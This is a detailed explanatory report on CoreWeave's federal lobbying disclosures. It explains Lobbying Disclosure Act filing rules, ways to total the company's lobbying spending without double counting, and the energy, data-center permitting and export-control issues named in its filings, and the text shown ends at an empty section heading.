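# CoreWeave's federal lobbying on AI infrastructure, energy and export controls

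## CoreWeave and what federal law makes it disclose

CoreWeave is an American cloud company that fills data centers with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and rents out their computing power to other companies. It began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto. According to Fortune (2024), it grew out of a hobby of three commodities traders in New Jersey, who mined cryptocurrency by using Nvidia GPUs to verify transactions on the ethereum network. NBC San Diego reported that after digital currency prices fell, the company bought more GPUs, took its present name and moved into graphics rendering and AI. So when the generative AI boom began at the end of 2022, it already owned the kind of hardware that AI developers wanted to rent.

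A CoreWeave customer typically rents a whole cluster of GPUs for about four years, paying 15–25% of the contract up front and the rest monthly, according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Cohere, Mistral and Nvidia itself among the customers. Microsoft alone accounted for 62% of 2024 revenue, according to prospectus figures in Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025). OpenAI has since also become one of the largest customers. CoreWeave filed for a stock market listing on March 3, 2025, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on March 28. An outside firm had lobbied for CoreWeave in Washington since 2023, and a month after the listing the company registered its own lobbyist.

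CoreWeave's business depends on several kinds of federal decisions, including those that affect electricity. A finished data center earns nothing until it has power, and a company that has sold four years of computing in advance has a strong interest in getting that power quickly. Utilities and states partly control interconnection, the process of connecting a power plant or a large electricity user to the grid, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets rules for interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. Construction can also raise federal permit questions. On-site gas turbines are subject to federal air standards, which state agencies largely administer, and building on wetlands can require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. *Behind the AI boom* (2025), a newsletter from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, linked the growth of lobbying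 to data centers and to the dispute over who pays for their energy.

Export controls are the US rules on which chips, technology and related services may go to which foreign countries and customers. They govern where abroad CoreWeave may install advanced Nvidia chips. A cloud company can also serve a foreign customer without shipping anything, by letting that customer use chips in a data center elsewhere, so any rule on such remote access would affect CoreWeave's main business. CoreWeave's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) names both energy and export controls on cloud services.

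### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires paid federal lobbyists to register and report each quarter. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House receive and publish the filings, and they explain the rules, most recently in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). The guidance does not have the force of law. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

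What CoreWeave must disclose depends on the definition of a "lobbying contact", which is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation, federal policy, the running of a federal program or a nomination before the Senate. Discussions about getting a federal permit or license count. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of the departments and political appointees below them. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered, so a conversation with a career licensing officer at the Commerce Department is not by itself a lobbying contact.

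A person is a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact and, over any three-month period, spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities. These activities include the contacts themselves and the research, planning and coordination behind them. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a law firm where one lawyer contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25% and contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns.

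Since January 1, 2025, a lobbying firm has also been exempt from registering for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying. An organization whose own employees lobby is exempt if its total lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less a quarter. For filings from 2021 through 2024, the limits were $3,000 and $14,000, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. The next adjustment comes in January 2029. Fees to outside firms count toward the $16,000, but only an organization that also employs a lobbyist has to register. A company that lobbies only through hired firms files nothing in its own name, so its lobbying appears only in those firms' reports.

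Once the tests are met, the registrant has 45 days to file an LD-1, the registration form. The 45 days start when the firm or organization hires someone to make more than one contact, or when an employee makes a second contact, whichever comes first (the 20% test applies in both cases). An outside firm files one LD-1 for each client, while an in-house registrant, an organization that registers because its own employees lobby for it, files only one. The form lists the lobbyists, the issues they expect to raise, any other organization that helps fund and direct the work, and any foreign entity with a large stake or a controlling role.

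### The quarterly report, line by line

Every registrant must file a quarterly activity report, the LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter, or on the next business day if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday. The deadlines for the 2025 reports were April 21, July 21 and October 20, 2025, and January 20, 2026. The Secretary and the Clerk cannot grant extensions. The first report covers the quarter in which the registrant was first required to register. The registrant must then file every quarter, even if it did no lobbying, until it files a termination.

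The same form serves outside firms and in-house registrants. The table follows the instructions in U.S. Congress' *LD User Manual* (2019).

| Line | What the filer enters |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Registrant's name, address and contact person; Senate and House identification numbers; the client, or "Self" for an in-house registrant |
| 8–11 | Year and quarter; boxes for an amended report, a termination or a quarter without activity |
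| 12 | Outside firms only: lobbying income from the client |
| 13–14 | In-house registrants only: total lobbying expenses, and the accounting method behind the figure |
| 15 | A three-letter issue code, such as CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology) or ENG (energy), with a separate page for each code |
| 16 | The specific issues line: a free-text description of the bills, provisions or executive actions at stake |
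| 17 | The chambers of Congress and the federal agencies contacted |
| 18 | The lobbyists active under that code, with a newly listed lobbyist's covered government posts from the previous 20 years |
| 19 | The interest of any foreign entity in the issues on line 16 |
| 20–28 | Changes to the registration: new addresses, departed lobbyists, dropped issue codes, affiliated organizations and foreign entities |
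| 29 | Listed lobbyists' convictions for bribery, fraud, tax evasion and similar offenses |

Each pair of identification numbers belongs to one registrant working for one client, so a researcher can use it to follow that relationship through years of reports even if a name or address changes.

Most of the substance is on line 16. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House tell filers that a bill number alone is inadequate, because a reader should be able to learn the client's issue from the report itself. Their model entry names a defense appropriations bill, then the title, then "all provisions relating to environmental restoration." Even that entry does not show whether the client wanted the money raised, cut or left alone, and the form has no field for the client's position.

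The report also has no space for the names of the officials whom the lobbyists met. *Page Two*, the House Clerk's instructions for lines 15 to 19, tells filers to enter only the chamber or agency, such as "Senate" or "Department of Agriculture," and to leave out the individual office. Filers list contacts by issue code, so if a company raises two subjects under one code and lists two agencies, the report doesn't show which agency heard about which subject. It also doesn't show the dates or number of meetings.

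Spending has the same weakness, only worse, because line 12 or 13 gives a single figure for the whole quarter. When a report lists two or more issues, readers can only guess how the money was divided among them. NOTUS's *Trump-Tied Lobbying Firms Are Cashing In* (2025) describes a rare exception, in which the lobbying firm Akin reported $1.2 million from Nippon Steel for the second quarter of 2025 and listed one issue, the company's merger with US Steel, so the whole sum belonged to that issue.

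### How to read the money

Filers give a good-faith estimate. If it is below $5,000, they tick a box; otherwise, they round it to the nearest $10,000. A firm with $5,700 of income, for example, reports $10,000. A reported $50,000 can mean anything between about $45,000 and $55,000, so over four such quarters rounding alone could put the annual total off by as much as $20,000 in either direction. That is negligible for a company spending millions, but it can be a large share of the total for one that has only just begun to lobby.

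An in-house registrant must include the fees it pays outside lobbying firms in its reported expenses. Those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two figures counts the fees twice. If a company reports $200,000 of expenses for a quarter and its outside firm reports $50,000 of income from it, the company's lobbying cost about $200,000, not $250,000. The in-house total also includes the part of any trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying, though the association reports that lobbying under its own name.

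The total also includes employees' time, even if they are not lobbyists. In one of the guidance's examples, a defense contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The executive spends too little time lobbying to qualify as a lobbyist, so the company does not list the executive's name, but it counts the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary. The same would apply if CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, made such a visit.

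What the total contains depends further on the box that the filer ticks on line 14:

- Method A uses the LDA's own definitions and is open to every organization.
- Method B uses a tax-law definition for nonprofits, so a company like CoreWeave cannot choose it.
- Method C uses the tax-law definition of lobbying costs that a business may not deduct.

In practice, a company chooses between Method A and Method C, and one that elects C must use it for the calendar year. Method C covers fewer executive branch officials but more kinds of activity. Slides on lobbying compliance by Gross (2025) list federal and state grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press officials on legislation, among the costs it adds. Method C also counts lobbying of state officials on legislation, and filers may not subtract any of these amounts. Reports under Method A therefore exclude state lobbying, while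 reports under Method C include its cost in a total that appears to be federal, without describing what the company sought from any state. The difference could be considerable for a data center business, which needs a good deal from states and their utility regulators.

Some federal advocacy also falls outside the definition of a lobbying contact. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, the text of the Act's definitions section, exempts testimony to a congressional committee, speeches and articles, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and comments filed in a public proceeding. A company that objects to a draft export rule through the Commerce Department's public comment process need not report the comment as a contact. Preparing the comment can still count as lobbying activity if that work also supports private lobbying contacts. Most of this material is public in hearing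 records and agency dockets, which often show a company's position more clearly than the LD-2 does.

The Government Accountability Office's annual audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), checked the accuracy of 101 LD-2s sampled from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, a period relevant to CoreWeave. Among reports of $5,000 or more, the auditors estimated that filers could document their income or expenses in 94% of cases, all their issue codes in 87% and all the individual lobbyists in 80%. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government posts. The law does not require filers to keep supporting documents, so a missing document does not prove that an entry is false. The audit also does not cover people who should have registered but did not. Knowing violations carry civil fines of up to $200,000, and corrupt ones up to five years in prison,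 but Dan Auble of OpenSecrets told NOTUS that the definitions behind the 20% test are "flexible and poorly enforced."

### The official database and OpenSecrets

The filings are in the official LDA database, which anyone can search and download. The database is the primary record and holds each form as the registrant signed it, along with any later amendments. Congress's two filing offices must keep each report for at least six years, so reports from 2023 must stay on file until at least 2029.

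OpenSecrets is a secondary source. It says it takes its lobbying data from the Senate Office of Public Records and adds its own processing and research. Its annual totals for a company are therefore calculations that depend on when it downloaded the data and how it handled overlapping reports. For example, *Lobbying Database* (2014), published under the group's former name, the Center for Responsive Politics, put all federal lobbying at $3.24 billion for 2013 and $2.41 billion for 2014. The 2014 total was incomplete because the group had downloaded the data on October 27, when only three quarters' reports had fallen due. An OpenSecrets total is a quick way to compare companies or years, but where it differs from the sum of CoreWeave's own filings, the filings are the better evidence.

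## Finding CoreWeave's filings and adding up the spending

At least three organizations have registered to lobby for CoreWeave. An outside firm registered first, in 2023. CoreWeave's registration in its own name took effect in April 2025, and a second outside firm, Crossroads Strategies, appears to have started late that year. The official database lists each as a separate registrant, so a search for CoreWeave as the registrant brings up only the company's own filings. A search for it as the client should also bring up the outside firms. That search needs to cover all years and allow for variations in the name, which appears in filings and databases as "CoreWeave", "CoreWeave, Inc." and "COREWEAVE INC." CoreWeave's LD-1 registration form gives the in-house registrant's identification numbers, 77078 for the House and 401109648 for the Senate.

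### The first outside firm

ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship*, a page built from the congressional filings, lists a registration for CoreWeave followed by reports for a third, a fourth and a first quarter. It omits the years, but one of the lobbyists, Samantha McLean, worked for Senator Ted Cruz until 2023, and the page already included the first-quarter report by June 2024. The reports therefore almost certainly cover the last two quarters of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, which means the engagement began between July and September 2023.

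ProPublica does not name the firm. The lobbyists suggest Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington lobbying firm, but that remains a guess until someone checks it against the registrant's name on the LD-1. All six lobbyists had held government posts:

| Lobbyist | Earlier government posts |
|---|---|
| Rachel Miller | Legislative assistant to Representative Eliot Engel (2000–2003) and Senator Dianne Feinstein (2003–2007) |
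| Stacey Rolland | Tax counsel to Representative Xavier Becerra (2007–2009); Treasury Department (2009–2010 and 2013–2016); senior policy adviser to Representative Nancy Pelosi (2010–2013) |
| Jay Driscoll | Legislative assistant to Senator Max Baucus (2001–2004) |
| Ryan McConaghy | Aide to Senator Charles Schumer (2001–2006) and Representative Hall (2007–2009); Senate Democrats' policy and communications center (2012–2017); assistant secretary for the Senate minority (2017–2018) |
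| Samantha McLean | Aide to Senator Jim DeMint (2012) and Senator Ted Cruz (2013–2023) |
| Cindy Brown | Chief of staff to Representative Ron Kind (2003–2009) |

Five of the six had worked for Democrats, who held the White House and the Senate in 2023. McLean had worked for two conservative Republican senators. In each of the two 2023 quarters, the firm reported contacting only the Senate, under the computer industry code, CPI. ProPublica shows no code or body contacted for the first quarter of 2024. The firm may not have lobbied that quarter, or the entry may be incomplete.

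ProPublica gives no income for any of these quarters. The registration implies only a minimum of $3,000 a quarter, the 2023 threshold. The page also doesn't show whether the firm kept CoreWeave as a client after March 2024. Readers can check this in the official database, which will have either a report for each later quarter or a dated termination if the firm complied with the law.

### CoreWeave's own registration

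CoreWeave's LD-1 registration took effect on April 28, 2025. Charles Hughes signed it on June 10, 43 days later and within the 45-day limit. Using the signature date as the start of in-house lobbying would therefore put it about six weeks too late.

Hughes is the only lobbyist on the form and, unlike the six at the outside firm, lists no past government job that lobbyists must disclose by law. The form uses two issue codes, CPI and SCI (science and technology). It gives no spending figure, but unless CoreWeave registered voluntarily, its lobbying expenses had passed the threshold of $16,000 a quarter or it expected them to.

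The company was building up its policy staff at the same time. In a press release of May 27, 2025, CoreWeave (2025) named Carl Holshouser vice president for government affairs. Holshouser had been executive vice president and head of federal policy and government relations at TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, and before that senior director for global government relations at Visa. Chief executive Michael Intrator said Holshouser would take a lead role in expanding the company's part in policy debates.

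The LD-1 doesn't list Holshouser, although Hughes signed it two weeks after the announcement. The omission isn't improper, because the head of a government affairs office can spend most of the week on strategy, hiring and state matters, and so stay below the 20% test that defines a lobbyist. If Holshouser later met the test, CoreWeave had to add the name on line 18 of a quarterly report, along with any covered government post from the previous 20 years. This disclosure could matter because CoreWeave mentions Holshouser's experience on Capitol Hill without giving dates.

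Whether Holshouser counts as a lobbyist makes little difference to the spending total, since a share of the salary belongs in it either way. The accounting method may matter more, because under Method C the reported total would include some spending on state work, and Intrator said that state as well as federal policy would increasingly affect the business.

### Crossroads Strategies, and whether there are others

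congress.wiki, a secondary database, shows two reports from Crossroads Strategies, LLC, with CoreWeave as the client. One covers a fourth quarter and the other a first quarter, and together they come to $90,000. The site lists five lobbyists: Lauren Chandler, Lucia Panza, Mathew Lapinski, Todd Matthew Weiss and Salim Alameddin.

The years are missing here too. The fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 fit best, because if Crossroads had started a year earlier, it would have had to file more than two reports unless it stopped almost at once. It is also unclear how the $90,000 divides between the two quarters. The split can't be even if Crossroads rounded each amount to the nearest $10,000, as the rules require. One report might show $40,000 and the other $50,000, or the gap might be wider, for instance if the firm started work partway through the fourth quarter.

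Neither ProPublica's page nor congress.wiki lists any other firm, but this is weak evidence that none exists. ProPublica's page covers a single engagement, and congress.wiki omits two known registrants, the 2023 firm and CoreWeave itself. Only a client search of the official database can rule out a fourth registrant.

### The record by quarter

*Lobbying Update* (2026), from the financial data company Quiver Quantitative, reports a filing that lists $180,000 of lobbying for CoreWeave in the first quarter of 2026, but it does not identify the registrant. The table combines this figure with those from the other filings and runs to the third quarter of 2026, the most recent for which reports have come due.

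| Quarter | Registrant | Amount | Issue codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1–Q2 2023 | None known | None known | None known |
| Q3 2023 | First outside firm | No figure found | CPI |
| Q4 2023 | First outside firm | No figure found | CPI |
| Q1 2024 | First outside firm | No figure found | None shown |
| Q2 2024–Q1 2025 | First outside firm, unless it had stopped | No figures found | Not found |
| Q2 2025 | CoreWeave (first in-house report); first outside firm, unless it had stopped | No figures found | CPI and SCI on CoreWeave's registration |
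| Q3 2025 | The same | No figures found | Not found |
| Q4 2025 | The same | No figures found | Not found |
| Q4 2025 (probable) | Crossroads Strategies | Part of $90,000 | Not found |
| Q1 2026 (probable) | Crossroads Strategies | Rest of the $90,000 | Not found |
| Q1 2026 | CoreWeave or the first outside firm | $180,000 | Not found |
| Q2–Q3 2026 | CoreWeave and its outside firms, unless they had stopped | No figures found | Not found |

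Only two of the 13 quarters since the first firm began have a dollar figure, and one of those has only part of Crossroads' fee, so annual totals for 2024 and 2025 can't be calculated. The missing amounts belong on line 12 or line 13 of the individual reports, and a researcher filling in the table should also note which line each amount came from.

### Which figures to add

Adding the two known sums gives $270,000 for the winter of 2025–26. Whether that is right depends on who filed the $180,000 report.

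Crossroads was not the filer, since its two reports together came to only half as much. That leaves CoreWeave and the first outside firm, and there is evidence for each. The description of issues that Quiver Quantitative quotes begins almost word for word like the firm's 2023 registration, and quite unlike CoreWeave's own. However, $180,000 a quarter is $60,000 a month, at least twice what Crossroads can have received in the same quarter if it rounded correctly. An amount that large is easier to explain as a company total that covers staff and several firms. The similar wording doesn't rule this out, because an in-house filer that includes a firm's fees may well copy the firm's description of its work too. CoreWeave is the more likely filer, but confirming this requires checking the report itself.

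CoreWeave filed the report if the $180,000 is on line 13 (expenses), and an outside firm filed it if the amount is on line 12 (income).

Suppose $50,000 of Crossroads' money fell in the first quarter of 2026 and $40,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025.

- If CoreWeave filed the report, its lobbying in the first quarter cost $180,000. Crossroads' $50,000 is already inside that figure, because an in-house registrant must include what it pays outside firms. The remaining $130,000 covers employees, any other firm, the lobbying share of trade association dues and other costs. Adding Crossroads' fee on top would give $230,000 and count $50,000 twice.
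- If the first outside firm filed it, the two firms together received $230,000, and adding them is correct as a total for outside fees. CoreWeave's own report for the quarter should then show at least $230,000, and that larger figure would be the company's total.

The general rule is to use line 13 alone for any quarter with an in-house report, and to add up the firms' line 12 figures only for quarters without one. In both cases above, the known figures show only that CoreWeave's lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 cost at least about $180,000, or $175,000 allowing for rounding.

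Subtracting the firms' income from the company's expenses also gives a rough estimate of what CoreWeave spent on its own staff and dues. If the result is negative by more than rounding can explain, one of the reports may be wrong, or someone else may have paid part of a firm's bill. Line 12 of the form, as reproduced in Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2026), includes "all payments to the registrant by any other entity" for lobbying on the client's behalf, so a firm can report more income for CoreWeave's account than CoreWeave paid.

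Amended reports can also cause double counting, because a download may include both the original and the corrected version for the same quarter. The sum should include only the latest version.

### Why 2025 breaks the series

Through March 2025, the known filings show only one lobbying firm's income from CoreWeave. From the second quarter of 2025, they also show CoreWeave's own expenses, a broader measure that includes Hughes's and Holshouser's lobbying time, travel and dues as well as outside fees. The reported total would therefore have risen that spring even if the company had lobbied no more than before. Part of the rise may reflect more lobbying, since CoreWeave was hiring people for this work. But employees could have lobbied before April 28, 2025 without meeting the tests for registration, and no filing would show what that cost. The second quarter is also a poor base for measuring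 growth because the registration took effect four weeks into it.

In a hypothetical example, a lobbying firm charges CoreWeave $50,000 in every quarter of 2025, and the company's own staff cost another $100,000 a quarter from April on. The correct total is $50,000 for the first quarter and $150,000 for each of the other three, or $500,000 for the year. The apparent tripling in the second quarter comes entirely from staff costs that the first-quarter figure did not cover. Adding up every report in the database would give $650,000, because the firm's fees for the last three quarters would be counted twice.

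The same arithmetic can check OpenSecrets' annual totals, though no complete year of CoreWeave figures is available yet for comparison. Once the missing amounts are filled in, OpenSecrets' 2025 total should equal the outside firm's income for the first quarter plus CoreWeave's expenses for the other three. If the total is too high by exactly the outside fees from April to December, OpenSecrets has counted those fees twice. If it is too low by about one quarter's spending, OpenSecrets probably downloaded its data before the last reports arrived. For 2023 and 2024, which have no known in-house reports, its totals should match the outside firms' income.

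### The political action committee

In September 2025 CoreWeave also set up a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives money to election campaigns. CoreWeave Inc. Federal PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2025), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on September 8, names CoreWeave as the connected organization and lists the committee's number as C00919001. The PAC's treasurer is Russell H. Miller. Based on the e-mail addresses on the form, he appears to work at a political law practice in Burlingame, California. Miller has since replaced Hughes as the contact person for CoreWeave's lobbying registration, so the same practice may now handle both PAC and lobbying disclosures.

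The PAC's money does not belong in the lobbying total. Federal law bars a corporation from giving its own funds to federal candidates, so a corporate PAC collects voluntary donations, mostly from executives, other employees and shareholders, and passes them on. The company pays for lobbying with its own money. If an employee gives $1,000 to the PAC and the PAC gives it to a senator's campaign, CoreWeave's line 13 stays the same. If Hughes then spends a day preparing for and attending a meeting with that senator's staff about an energy bill, the cost of that day goes on line 13.

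The two kinds of money also appear on different forms. As GAO explains, lobbyists report their political contributions twice a year on the LD-203, which is separate from the LD-2. The PAC also reports its receipts and donations to the FEC, so the same donation to a candidate can appear in both places, and a researcher should count it only once. The PAC's statement of organization contains no amounts, but its later FEC reports list what it raised and to whom it gave.

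## Reading what CoreWeave lobbied on: energy, data centers and export controls

The known filings for CoreWeave describe its lobbying issues in three different ways:

| Quarter | Filer and form | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | First outside firm, LD-1 | "Issues related to artificial intelligence computing and data processing" |
| Q2 2025 | CoreWeave, LD-1 | "Energy generation and interconnection, export controls related to cloud services" |
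| Q1 2026 | CoreWeave or the first outside firm, LD-2 | "Issues related to artificial intelligence computing and data centers", plus Executive Orders 14141 and 14363 |

The 2023 wording, from ProPublica, could cover almost any federal question about AI, from research money to chip supply. CoreWeave's own registration was far more specific. The 2026 wording, quoted by Quiver Quantitative, replaces "data processing" with "data centers" and adds two presidential orders. For Crossroads Strategies, the other outside firm, congress.wiki mentions data center development and AI, but this is the site's summary and may not match the firm's wording.

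A registration partly describes lobbying that is only expected, so the wording of CoreWeave's doesn't prove that Charles Hughes, its registered lobbyist, raised either subject with anyone. To check whether he did, a researcher needs line 16 of CoreWeave's quarterly reports for 2025, which should be in the official database.

The issue codes can mislead too. CoreWeave listed energy first but registered only under CPI and SCI, not ENG (energy) or TRD (trade). If its quarterly reports use the same codes, anyone who searches only for ENG will miss its energy lobbying. In its *Lobbying Report* for the fourth quarter of 2025, Oracle, which also rents out AI computing, used ENG for data center power and TRD for export controls on AI.

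Quiver Quantitative's quotation repeats the phrase about computing and data centers three times. Since filers complete a separate page for each code, the 2026 report probably had three codes, one with Order 14141, one with Order 14363 and one with neither order. The quotation doesn't mention export controls, but the full report may, because Quiver Quantitative presents the quotation as a sample of the issues.

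None of these lines shows what CoreWeave wanted. Its public statements give some indication, but there is no evidence that its lobbyists asked for the same things in private.

### Energy and permitting

On September 12, 2024, more than seven months before CoreWeave registered its own lobbyist, chief executive Michael Intrator attended a White House meeting on power, permits and workers for large AI data centers. The White House (2024) listed 12 industry participants, including the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials up to the secretaries of energy and commerce. It announced several measures the same day:

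- A task force would coordinate policy and have agencies name a single point of contact, which helps a builder who needs approvals from several of them.
- The Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates reviews of large projects, would set timetables for agency decisions, so that a builder could plan construction around them.
- The Army Corps of Engineers would identify nationwide permits that suit data centers. A nationwide permit approves a type of work in advance, which can spare a builder an individual application to fill a small area of wetland.
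- The Energy Department would help data center owners find loans, grants and tax credits, and would share information on closed coal sites, where a builder may be able to reuse the grid connection.

The White House did not record who had asked for what, so these measures can't be treated as CoreWeave's requests. CoreWeave's *New Actions Tied to AI, Data Centers Unveiled at Recent White House*, a brief notice about the meeting, lists no requests either. Lobbying filings may not mention Intrator's visit, because CoreWeave had no registration of its own in 2024 and its outside firm had to report only the firm's own work.

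CoreWeave explained what it wanted in much more detail in a statement for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, ten days after its registration took effect. In it, CoreWeave (2025) called approvals for power projects and data centers "often a critical bottleneck" and set out several goals.

| What CoreWeave asked for | What it would do for a data center builder |
|---|---|
| Predictable timelines and shorter waits for feasibility studies and interconnection | A utility or grid operator studies whether the network can carry a large new load and what upgrades it needs. With an earlier answer, the builder can settle the site, budget and opening date sooner. |
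| More power generation, from diverse sources | More utilities could promise enough electricity, and competition for scarce power would push up prices less. |
| Expanded and modernized transmission | Builders could use sites farther from power plants and would less often have to wait for new lines. |
| Streamlined permitting "while maintaining appropriate oversight" | Agencies could review a project at the same time instead of one after another, which would reduce the risk that one late decision holds up the whole site. |
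| Nationally consistent rules in the most critical areas | A company could use one design and one compliance program in several states. |

CoreWeave did not tie any of this to a particular bill, regulation or deadline, or say who should pay for new lines and power plants. For more detail, it referred senators to a submission by the Data Center Coalition, a trade group it belongs to. That submission may contain more precise requests, but the coalition represents many companies, so its requests are not evidence of what CoreWeave's own lobbyist sought.

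In the registration, "interconnection" could refer to power plants, data centers or both. The Senate statement helps clarify this, since CoreWeave discussed both there. Connecting very large electricity users to the grid has since become a common subject of federal lobbying. *Data Center Boom Sparks Lobbying Surge* (Cama, 2026) lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's work on the issue among the main topics of data center lobbying in spring 2026.

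Two presidential orders of 2025 tried to speed up construction in different ways. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three federal sites to lease for advanced AI data centers that were to be running by the end of 2027. Builders would get land that officials had already screened for nearby transmission lines and likely permit problems. In return, companies had to finance the infrastructure and match the growth in demand with new clean power.

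President Trump replaced it on July 23 with Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order has no clean power condition and supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment. It directs agencies to:

- identify or create categorical exclusions, which spare certain types of work a full environmental review;
- put more projects on the Permitting Council's public schedules;
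- consider a new nationwide permit for data center work;
- offer financial support and federal land.

Much of this resembles the faster permitting that CoreWeave requested 11 weeks earlier. But other companies wanted it too, and there is no documented evidence that CoreWeave influenced the order.

The benefit to CoreWeave also depends on the project. The order applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. CoreWeave's sites averaged about 11 megawatts of active power at the end of 2024, so the order would help with its new large campuses but not with sites of its usual size. Faster federal reviews make little difference to a project that needs no federal permit, land or money.

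CoreWeave told the Senate that federal action alone would not solve the power problem, and its dealings with Texas show why. Gina Hinojosa won the November 2026 election for governor after promising to pause new data centers until the state had rules for them. *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Intrator wrote to Hinojosa four days after the election, offering to work with her transition team on finishing projects that already had permits and on setting clear, lasting standards for new ones. Finishing the permitted projects would protect money already spent and delivery dates promised to customers. Lasting standards, even strict ones, would let a builder estimate the cost of water, power and grid upgrades before committing to a site.

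Carl Holshouser, CoreWeave's head of government affairs, helped write the letter. He said separately that families should not pay for new power lines and plants, which goes further on cost than the Senate statement. The letter was not a federal lobbying contact because it went to an incoming state official and concerned state rules.

### How export controls reach a cloud company

When CoreWeave sends Nvidia servers from the United States to a data center abroad, it is exporting them even if it still owns them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a license.

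The AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have set worldwide limits on such shipments. It left 18 close allies largely unrestricted, capped the computing power that could go to most other countries, and kept tight restrictions on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A large US cloud company could have obtained a general authorization to build abroad if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one capped country, such as India. Britain, Norway, Sweden and Spain, where CoreWeave had or planned sites, were all among the 18 allies, so the rule would have affected mainly its expansion elsewhere.

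On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Five days earlier, in a part of its Senate statement headed "Global Diffusion of the American AI Stack", CoreWeave had argued that controls should:

- focus on "genuine and demonstrable threats to national security";
- take account of the harm to American companies abroad;
- be coordinated with allies.

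Caps on countries that pose no such threat are hard to reconcile with these principles, but CoreWeave did not name the rule or ask for its withdrawal. BIS had abandoned the rule by the time Hughes signed the registration on June 10. The phrase "export controls related to cloud services" could refer to contacts about the rule before May 13, but any later lobbying must have concerned something else.

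One likely subject of CoreWeave's export-control lobbying is remote access, such as a Chinese developer renting time on chips in an American data center. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. But BIS had warned in May 2025 that providers might need a license if they knew a Chinese customer was training AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

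The House voted 369–22 on January 12, 2026 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities for which BIS can require licenses and impose penalties. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network, including a cloud service, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition would apply whether CoreWeave's GPUs were in New Jersey or Norway. Mistral, a French customer of CoreWeave, would count as a foreign person, though BIS could not restrict its access without a finding of serious risk. The definition includes negligent access and the penalties extend to those who provide it, so a cloud company would have good reason to check who owns each customer and what that customer is training.

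The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The advocacy group FDD Action was still promoting it in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes another bill from June, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports a move in July to add three China-focused export control measures to the annual defense bill. On November 16, Commerce issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). A 2026 filing that mentions only "export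 controls" could refer to any of these.

The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. This would give CoreWeave priority over Chinese buyers when chips were scarce. However, Nvidia, which opposed the bill, is CoreWeave's main chip supplier as well as a customer and shareholder. Senators put the act in their version of the defense bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

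CoreWeave has documented its interest in cloud export controls in general, but neither its known filings nor its Senate statement names the diffusion rule or either bill. Its principles don't settle the matter either. A ban on remote access by Chinese military contractors would fit its call for precise targeting, while a license requirement for many ordinary foreign customers would not. Oracle's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 shows how much more a filer can disclose:

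| Measure | Named in CoreWeave's known filings | Named in Oracle's report |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | No | Yes |
| GAIN AI Act | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14141 | Yes, Q1 2026 | No |
| Executive Order 14318 | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14363 | Yes, Q1 2026 | Yes |

Even so, Oracle did not report whether it supported or opposed the bills, and it described its energy lobbying in terms as general as CoreWeave's. Such wording is common in the industry. Amazon's lobbying issues for the same quarter included "data centers," "grid modernization" and "energy production" (Spotlight PA, 2026).

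### Federal agencies as customers

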